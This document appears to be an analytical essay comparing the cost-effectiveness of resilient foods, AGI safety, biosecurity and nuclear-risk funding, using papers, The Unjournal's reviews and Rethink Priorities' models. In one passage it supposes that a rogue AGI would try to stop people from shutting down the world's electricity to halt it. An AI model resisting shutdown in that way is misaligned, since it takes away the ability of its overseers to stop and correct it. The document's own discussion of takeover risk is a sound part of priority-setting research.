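The commenter argued that the changes since 2021 roughly cancel out, because shorter timelines hurt resilient foods while higher safety spending and greater nuclear risk help them. The table partly supports this. Shorter timelines and higher AI risk reduce the lead of resilient foods a lot, and higher safety spending restores some of it. Both models lower the yearly chance of war as years pass without one, so a shorter window would also have a somewhat higher yearly risk, which would raise Sandberg's figures by up to 40%. With the short timelines used for the break-even ratio, and before allowing any time for preparation, the ratios fall to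 about 2 and 0.4.

The last row affects the result far more than any of the AI inputs. With Ord's figure, AGI safety work does 25 to 90 times as much good per dollar as resilient foods. The break-even calculation gives a similar answer. If $100 million spent on resilient foods prevents 30% of the long-run damage from nuclear war, each 1% costs $3.3 million, about 40 times the $80,000 at which nuclear work matches AI safety. Resilient foods are still about 75 times cheaper per 1% than the campaign to keep high-risk AI out of nuclear command systems, so they deserve serious consideration from a funder who has decided to work on nuclear risk.

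If the paper's AGI sub-model assumes a similar level of risk, the same changes to the AI inputs cut the electricity ratios to about a third, from 100 to roughly 30 for the poll-based inputs and from 0.2 to 0.07 for Sandberg's. The two sets still differ several hundredfold, and a factor of 13 comes from the poll-based set's assumption that preparation prevents 40% of the damage instead of 3%. The poll-based set also has a higher yearly chance of a global loss of industry (0.3% against 0.09%), a larger share of the future lost (16% against 7%) and a lower cost. Including smaller disasters that disable a tenth of industry roughly doubles the poll-based total but adds very little to Sandberg's. The paper reports finding no estimate of the chance of a coordinated cyberattack on the world's grids, and AI that finds software flaws quickly has probably raised that chance.

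This matters less to the case based on saving people alive today. Denkenberger and Pearce estimated in 2016 that preparing for 10% food shortfalls would save a life for between $0.20 and $400. The AGI sub-model gives $16 to $12,000 per life. The food estimate doesn't require an assumption about how much of the future a famine would destroy.

### What treating the sub-models as independent leaves out

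The foods paper describes its two sub-models, one of a sun-blocking disaster and one of an AGI catastrophe, as separate universes, and says they ought to interact. Weighting each rescued future by its value corrects for one interaction, but others are harder to quantify.

A nuclear war might stop anyone from ever building AGI, or delay it by decades. Both papers also suggest that a catastrophe could leave people with worse values, which AGI might then make permanent. This effect is strongest if AGI arrives soon after the disaster. After a global loss of industry, AGI would take much longer to arrive, and the 2021 paper notes that the bad values might have faded by then.

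Preparation could also help against AI directly. The 2021 paper mentions that people might shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI. Governments that knew how to feed everyone without power could do this more easily, and fewer people would die if they did. The benefit would count under AI safety, as with biodefences that block a takeover by pathogen. Its size depends on whether a shutdown would work, and a capable AI would presumably try to prevent one.

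### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the paper 40 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, who builds probabilistic models, gave it 80. Bates's score deserves the most weight on whether the cost-effectiveness result holds, because Janzwood felt unqualified to judge the modelling and Hanea had no experience with catastrophic risk.

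Bates objected mainly to the comparison itself. A ratio between two uncertain programmes can look impressive because the second one is poor, and it doesn't show whether the first is worth doing at all. Bates wanted a comparison with doing nothing, partly because companies might develop resilient foods for profit if shortfalls made ordinary food expensive. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) said they had chosen AGI safety because many people consider AGI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not divert it from AGI safety.

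They also compared their estimate for resilient foods, about 500 basis points of existential risk reduction per billion dollars, with Open Philanthropy's estimate of 0.05 for its own last dollars. That makes resilient foods 10,000 times as cost-effective. A gap that large is more likely to come from optimistic inputs than from a major funder missing such a good opportunity.

Bates found it absurd on its face that $86 million could remove about 40% of the long-run damage from a nuclear war. The cost estimate seemed to include nothing for spreading the knowledge or for raw materials, and it assumed that supply chains would survive. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. Doubling the cost would halve every ratio for resilient foods.

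Bates also criticised the lack of discounting, which they accepted as a subject for future work. Longtermists reject discounting future lives merely because they are in the future, but they have to allow for the chance that something ends the benefit early. Assuming that the programme stops being useful at the transition partly accounts for that chance.

The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. Eight of the 32 researchers contacted replied. Two were co-authors of the paper, and four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on resilient foods and ran the survey. The respondents estimated that ALLFED's work, at a cost of under $1 million, had already reduced the long-run damage a nuclear war would cause by 4%. Sandberg estimated 0.4%. Bates suggested rerunning the analysis without the affiliated respondents, and pointed out that Sandberg's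 model amounts to a survey of one person, who is also a co-author. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey-based inputs before choosing his own.

Denkenberger and Tieman work for ALLFED, and Janzwood counts three of the four researchers as associated with it, so they could benefit if funders followed their advice. Janzwood thought this was hard to avoid, because few people study a subject this closely without a stake in it, and he considered the paper's disclosure sufficient. Two of the four have also published on AGI safety. In the forum version of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, the researchers wrote that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money.

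An estimate from outside the group is much less favourable. In *Speedrun*, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated that pilot projects to test how fast the world could scale up resilient foods would cost about $260 million per basis point of existential risk reduced. The response to The Unjournal implies about $2 million. Buhl called the estimate extremely rough and gave a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The median price of AI safety work in the break-even comparison was $27 million per basis point. For the same reduction, the pilots would cost nearly ten times as much on Buhl's central estimate, but about a twelfth as much at the low end of the range.

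## Rethink Priorities' models and the inputs that decide their results

Denkenberger and colleagues compared two programmes by drawing uncertain inputs at random thousands of times. In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released a web tool that uses the same technique to compare existential risk work, global health and farmed animal welfare. Another model in the same series of reports estimates the value of preventing extinction year by year. Neither model contains AI scenarios, so a user who expects an AI transition within decades has to express that belief through inputs meant for other things.

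### How the cross-cause model works

The tool, called the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, estimates how many years of healthy life a project adds for every $1,000 spent. For existential risk work, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The user gives the project a cost, a chance of having any effect, a chance that the effect is harmful, and a range for the proportional change in yearly risk.
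2. The user divides the future into "risk eras", each with its own length and yearly chance of extinction.
3. The computer draws a value at random from each range. It then decides, also at random, whether the project works, does nothing or backfires, and whether a catastrophe strikes.
4. If the project prevented extinction in that draw, the computer counts all the years that people go on to live. If the project caused extinction, it subtracts them. In most draws neither happens.
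5. The computer repeats this 150,000 times and averages the results.

The tool also counts deaths in disasters that humanity survives. By default it ignores everything after the year 3023 and caps the population at what the Earth can support. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades.

One of the default projects, an "AI Misalignment Megaproject", costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. One reader thought that so much money should give a better chance. The team replied that the technical problem might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough to solve without the project, and that persuading developers to adopt a solution would be difficult either way.

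Another comment estimated that the project would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 0.6 percentage points, each basis point costs $130 million to $330 million. The break-even comparison with AI safety used an average price of $7.4 million per basis point, which is 18 to 45 times lower. In a conference talk on these models, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) reports that researchers surveyed typically estimated that an effective project reduces risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Even the top of that range implies $100 million per basis point.

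At $100 million per basis point, a 1% proportional cut in a 20% takeover risk costs $2 billion. A 1% proportional cut in engineered pandemic risk could then cost up to $37 million, rather than $2.7 million, and still be as cost-effective. Protective equipment that halved pandemic risk for $500 million, or $10 million per 1%, would therefore be more cost-effective than AI safety work even at Ord's original risk estimate. The surveys cover existential risk projects in general, though, and AI safety work may be cheaper than the average.

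### Why 150,000 draws are too few

When a user includes a long future in the model, the average result for existential risk work switches between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of draws.

A commenter guessed that this happens because too few of the 150,000 draws matter. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, only one or two will. If a quarter of the draws that matter are backfires and every future is equally valuable, a run would give a positive average about 55% of the time, zero 33% of the time and a negative average 12% of the time. With a billion draws, about 10,000 would matter, and the average would usually be within a few per cent of the true value. The real model needs more draws because futures differ enormously in value, and one can outweigh all the others.

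One user modeled the small biosecurity project with humanity expanding at 90% of the speed of light and the later yearly risk lowered to 1 in 100 million, but the result hardly changed. The chance of extinction was so low that the user's runs probably included no prevented extinctions, so the average reflected only the value of preventing smaller disasters, regardless of the size of the future.

A formula avoids the problem and gives the answer at once because it multiplies the probabilities directly. In the three-scenario example, the 1% programme prevents a catastrophe in about one case in 5,300. A run of 150,000 draws would contain about 28 such cases, so the estimate would typically be off by about a fifth. The commenter suggested calculating the project's effect on extinction exactly and using random draws only for the value of the future. In reply to a related suggestion, the developers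 said that random draws suit a model whose structure keeps changing, but that they were adding direct calculation where they could.

Most of the changes the team announced after the release were similarly technical. It planned to let users run billions of draws, corrected an error in the units of a shrimp welfare project, and decided to stop reporting cost per healthy year, which is infinite in every draw where a project does nothing. None of these changes added AI scenarios to the tool. Clatterbuck presented it in 2024 as a way to see how changing uncertain inputs affects the results.

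### Entering an AI timeline by hand

One critic objected that some projects could lower risk permanently, for example by helping to build an aligned superintelligence. Derek Shiller, who wrote the model's overview, suggested as a workaround that someone who expects aligned superintelligence within 100 years could set the risk very low after the next century and treat the project as a small boost to the superintelligence's arrival. He added that a user might not think either aligned superintelligence or extinction is inevitable.

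The same method works for shorter timelines. A user who expects the transition in ten years would enter a yearly risk of 0.1% for ten years and almost zero afterwards. The table compares the 1% programme's value under this method with its value from three scenarios, using the short and long timelines from the break-even comparison.

| Years until an aligned transition | One risk path | Three scenarios |
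|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000030 | 0.000039 |
| 10 | 0.000100 | 0.000109 |
| 30 | 0.000296 | 0.000236 |

The figures for ten years are close only because two errors nearly cancel. Leaving the delay scenario out of the single path makes the programme look worse, and leaving out takeover makes it look better. The single path's result is 23% too low with short timelines, where the missing delay matters more, and 25% too high with long timelines.

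The user could try to include takeover by adding it to the extinction risk in the first era. But they would then have to reduce a biosecurity project's proportional cut to match, or they would repeat the double counting that made the 1% programme look 18 times too valuable. Spreading the takeover risk evenly also gets its timing wrong. A world rescued from a pandemic in year five would face only an 11% chance of takeover in the remaining years, but if takeover comes at the transition, the full 20% risk is still ahead.

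A bigger limitation is that AI safety work in this model can lower the risk of extinction, as pandemic work does, but can't turn a bad future into a good one. The model gives everyone in the future the same welfare as people today and includes no outcome that humanity survives but that is as bad as extinction. If AI systems took control and left people alive, the model would count those people's lives in full. Greenblatt estimates that loss of control is about 300 times as likely as a future in which nobody is left to use the resources. If that is right, the model omits most existential risk.

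Users can recover some of what is missing by running the tool once for each scenario with different risk eras, ending the takeover run at the date of the takeover, and weighting the three averages by the scenario probabilities. This still leaves out any effect the project has on those probabilities, which users would have to value separately.

### The thousand-year cut-off

If the later yearly risk is s and the model counts only the next N years, the number of years humanity can expect to live through is:

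expected years = (1 - (1 - s)^N) / s

Without a limit, this equals the 1 / s used earlier. A limit of 1,000 years leaves N = 990 after a ten-year window. The table shows how the limit affects the three-scenario example, assuming 100 million births a year.

| Later yearly risk | Expected years, no limit | Expected years within 990 | Future lives the 1% programme saves, no limit | Future lives saved, with the limit |
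|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 629 | 11 million | 6.8 million |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 985 | 1.1 billion | 10.7 million |

The limit reduces a thousandfold difference to about tenfold. It also largely determines how much of the result can come from future lives. The programme saves about 1.5 million people alive today, and future lives outnumber them by at most about seven to one with the limit, but could outnumber them by 700 to one or far more without it.

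A limit like this affects pandemic work and AI safety work differently if the delayed future is riskier than the aligned one, which can change their ranking. Without a limit, a delayed world with a yearly risk of 0.1% is worth only 0.01 times as much as an aligned future with a yearly risk of 0.001%. Counting only the first thousand years, it is worth 0.64 times as much. The break-even ratio falls from 39 to 16, so the limit more than doubles the relative value of non-AI work with the same risk estimates.

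One critic thought the thousand-year limit was far too short for longtermists and several times too long for anyone making a common-sense case based on the next few generations. Rethink Priorities said its team had disagreed about the limit and settled on a compromise.

Another critic thought the defaults undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20, since surviving the present dangers could lead to the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives. A reader answered that, with today's population, reaching that number would require an existential risk of about 10^-60 per century. The critic expected a far larger population, and thought that even a modest chance of almost no risk would preserve most of the value. The team pointed out that users can change the cut-off, the speed of expansion and the number of people per star. It also conceded that the model cannot represent every pattern of growth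 and breaks down in the very distant future.

### Time, speed and correlation

Beyond the default cut-off, humanity in the model spreads from the solar system at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume, and so the number of people alive, grows with the cube of time. The total amount of life over all years is therefore proportional to the cube of the speed and the fourth power of the time until extinction. Doubling the speed gives eight times as much life, and doubling the time gives 16 times as much. This is why Rethink Priorities' main conclusion was that these two inputs matter more than anything else, including how good each life is.

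Nobody knows either input to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error in the time until extinction changes the total ten-thousandfold. Most of the expected value then comes from rare draws in which several inputs fall at the extremes of their ranges. Rethink Priorities concluded that the often arbitrary limits a user sets for these ranges can decide the result. It found the same pattern, to a lesser degree, in ordinary short-term projects.

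The model also draws every input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that this could reverse its conclusions, for example if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would expand fast.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of possible futures involve fast expansion and are worth 1,000 units each, while the rest are worth 1. A project changes extinction risk by a fixed amount, but a quarter of the time it backfires and raises the risk instead of lowering it. If backfires are equally common in both kinds of future, the project is worth about 100 units. If it backfires in 10% of the slow futures and 85% of the fast ones, which is still a quarter overall, it is worth about -139. Its value becomes negative once the chance of backfire in fast futures passes roughly 50%.

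AI could produce a link like this, because a careless safety project might speed up the same capable AI systems that would make rapid expansion possible. A correlation strong enough to reverse the result is an extreme assumption, but a weaker correlation could still remove much of the project's value. Rethink Priorities does not name a particular correlation that it considers decisive, and it suggests that independence may be the best available assumption without a specific proposal.

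One reader noticed a related problem when comparing causes. The tool samples shared assumptions, such as the level of existential risk, separately for each project. This doesn't affect a comparison of averages, but it can distort the estimated chance that one project does more good than another, the kind of figure that Denkenberger and colleagues call "confidence".

### Defaults the team would not defend

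Rethink Priorities wanted to provide fairly authoritative default values, but it could not reach agreement on them and told users not to trust them. Critics replied that most users would keep the defaults, particularly the funders the team most wanted to influence. The team agreed that this was a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults that reflect different views.

The default settings affect the results for existential risk. One reader noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as two projects on AI alignment, though the risk of extinction from natural disasters is tiny. The team explained that under the defaults for natural disasters and biological risk, much of the value over the next thousand years comes from preventing disasters that humanity would survive, and it saw nothing obviously wrong with this.

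That is reasonable for a funder who cares about the next few generations, but the ranking can't be used for the longtermist question, because the AI projects and the natural disaster project do different kinds of good. Extending the cut-off by a million years would raise the value of preventing extinction but not the value of preventing an ordinary earthquake or eruption. Another reader pointed out that the tool also models no long-term effects for global health projects, so a longer horizon can only favour existential risk work. The team replied that modelling such side effects would add so much noise that the choice of which ones to include could determine the result.

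### A year-by-year model of extinction

The companion model leaves out random draws and animals and concentrates on how the risk and the value of the future change over time. In the technical report, Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives each future year t its own risk, r_t, and its own value, v_t. The expected value of the future is:

(1 - r_1) × v_1 + (1 - r_1) × (1 - r_2) × v_2 + ...

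A programme lowers the risk r in some years by a fraction, and its value is the new total minus the old one. In the report's example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to a 20% chance of extinction, and 0.01% a year after that. The future lasts at most 10,000 years, and every year is worth the same. Halving the risk for five years raises the expected future from 5,116.5 years to 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6 years. This is 0.56% of the expected future, because the programme makes humanity 0.56% more likely to survive those five years.

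The report combines four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, fall once after a time of perils, return in a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. The report calls the dangerous periods "great filters". Value per year can stay constant or grow in four ways, one of which is growth with the cube of time, to represent settling space. For two of the five value paths, the table gives the value of a programme that cuts the yearly risk by 0.01% for five years, in units of one year of the world as it is now.

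| Risk path | Constant value | Value growing with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 |
| Gradually falling risk | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

The same programme's value varies by a factor of 110 million across the cells. Neither low later risk nor cubic growth is enough by itself to make the value high. Adding a second filter lowers the value by only about a fifth, so expecting several dangerous periods instead of one changes a funder's estimate little, provided that the periods are few and short.

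How long the programme's effect lasts matters more. Under the time of perils with constant value, extending the effect from five years to 50 makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the danger has passed by then. If the AI transition ended the danger in ten years, extending the effect beyond ten years would add little. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects lasting more than 50 years are rare, partly because politics and technology change and partly because someone else would probably have done something similar. An effect that lasted 2,000 years would be worth more with two great filters than with one, since it would still be working when the second arrived.

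The report also proves that the expected value stays finite even in an infinitely long universe, as long as the yearly risk doesn't fall to zero and value doesn't grow exponentially without a cap. A scenario with a tiny probability can still dominate the result if its finite value is large enough, although Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a shorter version of the report, infers that it can't. For example, someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance to the time of perils with cubic growth, and the remaining probability to constant risk and constant value, still gets over 99% of the programme's value from the one-in-a-million case.

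For users with views about AI, the companion model is easier to adapt than the cross-cause tool because it works year by year and accepts any risk path. Aligned superintelligence can be modeled as a path where risk falls after ten years, and delay as a path where it never falls. Takeover needs a path where value drops to zero or below. The report leaves out value paths with negative years and says that work to improve the value path deserves its own analysis. Clatterbuck concludes that changing how humanity persists may matter more than changing whether it does. This is a strong reason to include lock-in under AI or human control in the model, since AI safety work is mostly meant to prevent that kind of lock-in.

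### What risk aversion changes

The comparisons so far rank projects by their average result. Clatterbuck distinguishes three reasonable kinds of risk aversion. People who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes will usually favour work against extinction even more strongly. People who want their money to make a difference will dislike projects that probably achieve nothing or might do harm. People averse to ambiguity will avoid projects whose odds nobody knows.

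Some outcomes could be worse than extinction, and Clatterbuck mentions a long future under an AI dictatorship in which people are miserable. Someone who most wants to avoid that future should worry about projects that help humanity survive into it, and should give more weight to AI safety.

Rethink Priorities (2023) tested the effect of these attitudes on twelve invented existential risk projects costing $100 million each, and counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The report, by Laura Duffy, found that a project needs to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Two of the projects sit almost exactly at that level:

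| Project | Chance of lowering risk | Chance of raising risk | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 4 | 81% | 9% | 188 |
| Scenario 5 | 50% | 41% | 200 |

On average, Scenario 5 does slightly more good than Scenario 4. But for someone with even a slight preference for making a difference, Scenario 5 is worse than doing nothing, as is every project in the test that has a 45% chance of backfiring whenever it has any effect. Scenario 4 remains better than doing nothing when that preference is small to moderate. People who count a change in the probability of catastrophe as making a difference, even if no catastrophe would have happened, rate reliable projects like Scenario 4 much more highly.

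A funder who dislikes backfire might prefer some pandemic work, such as respirators, to a riskier AI project with a higher expected value. Clatterbuck, who flags her examples as speculation, rates protective equipment and air filtration as safe because they can hardly make an outbreak more likely and are useful even if no extinction-level pathogen ever appears. Hunting for dangerous viruses in the wild could have enormous benefits, but someone might misuse the findings. Among AI projects, she rates governance and evaluations as relatively safe, a pause as riskier because reckless developers might get ahead, and building new agentic abilities as the riskiest.

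### How the 2026 model treats the same inputs

The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, replaced the single cut-off date with separate weights for six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away. It also combines several worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitude to risk.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the choice of risk profile can affect funds' scores. Using a worldview that values only humans and gives effects beyond 500 years a tenth of their full weight, it scores each fund first on its average result and then with an "upside skeptical" profile, which discounts the most favourable draws.

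| Fund | Average result | Upside-skeptical result |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | -5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10^31 | -5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10^30 | -2.71 × 10^31 |
| Global health | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The profile turns all three existential risk funds from astronomically good to astronomically bad. It counts draws in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then cuts their weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. Suppose a project prevents extinction in 2% of draws, causes it in 0.5% and has no effect in the rest. The good draws are all at the top of the distribution, so their combined weight is only 0.07%, while the harmful draws keep their full 0.5%. The project therefore gets a negative score, even though it is four times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it.

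Someone who distrusts huge estimates of benefit has good reason to discount them, but should discount huge estimates of harm too. A profile that discounted both equally would still score the global health fund above many projects, because little of their estimated value would remain, but it would not make a project like that one look harmful.

In the first column, the AI safety fund scores only a tenth as much as biosecurity or nuclear work, although the break-even comparison put AI safety well ahead of both. The fund's much larger negative score in the second column suggests that the data reflect an assumption that AI grants are more likely to backfire, or do more damage when they do, which would also lower their average. Whether a funder should accept that assumption matters more to the ranking than how the model treats the far future, since all three funds draw their scores from the far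 future.

The way the model combines worldviews can matter just as much. Suppose a user is 80% confident in the skeptical profile and 20% confident in the average. If the model divides a $10 million budget between the two views in those proportions, global health gets $8 million and biosecurity $2 million. If it averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of 10^31 is far more than 20,000. The fund uses a mix of several such methods, and Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* states a preference for methods in which the worldviews bargain over the budget, partly to prevent one extreme view from determining the whole allocation.

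This model accounts for AI more directly than it did in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes a separate multiplier for each fund, replacing the flat discount used at the launch. The multiplier is below 1 if AI undermines the fund's work and above 1 if AI makes that work more valuable. Extinction is handled elsewhere.

A single multiplier still has to combine effects that work in opposite directions. For the 50-year pandemic safeguard from the discussion of displacement, the right figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5, depending on how dangerous AI makes the years before it replaces the safeguard. Someone who enters 0.9 might believe that AI changes little or that two large effects cancel, and the model gives the same result either way. In the fund's own allocation, Rethink Priorities also uses the same AI estimates under every worldview, so the multiplier is the same whether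 the transition is expected in 2028 or 2070.

In the walkthrough's data, the biosecurity fund stays ahead of the AI safety fund unless AI removes more than 90% of the biosecurity fund's value. Biosecurity and nuclear work are so close that a change of about 1% in either score would swap them. Rethink Priorities calls the division of total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes uncertain, and warns that small changes in it can move large parts of the budget. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics are 33 times as great an existential risk as nuclear war, so the biosecurity and nuclear funds could tie only if each dollar cut nuclear risk by 33 times as large a proportion as pandemic risk.
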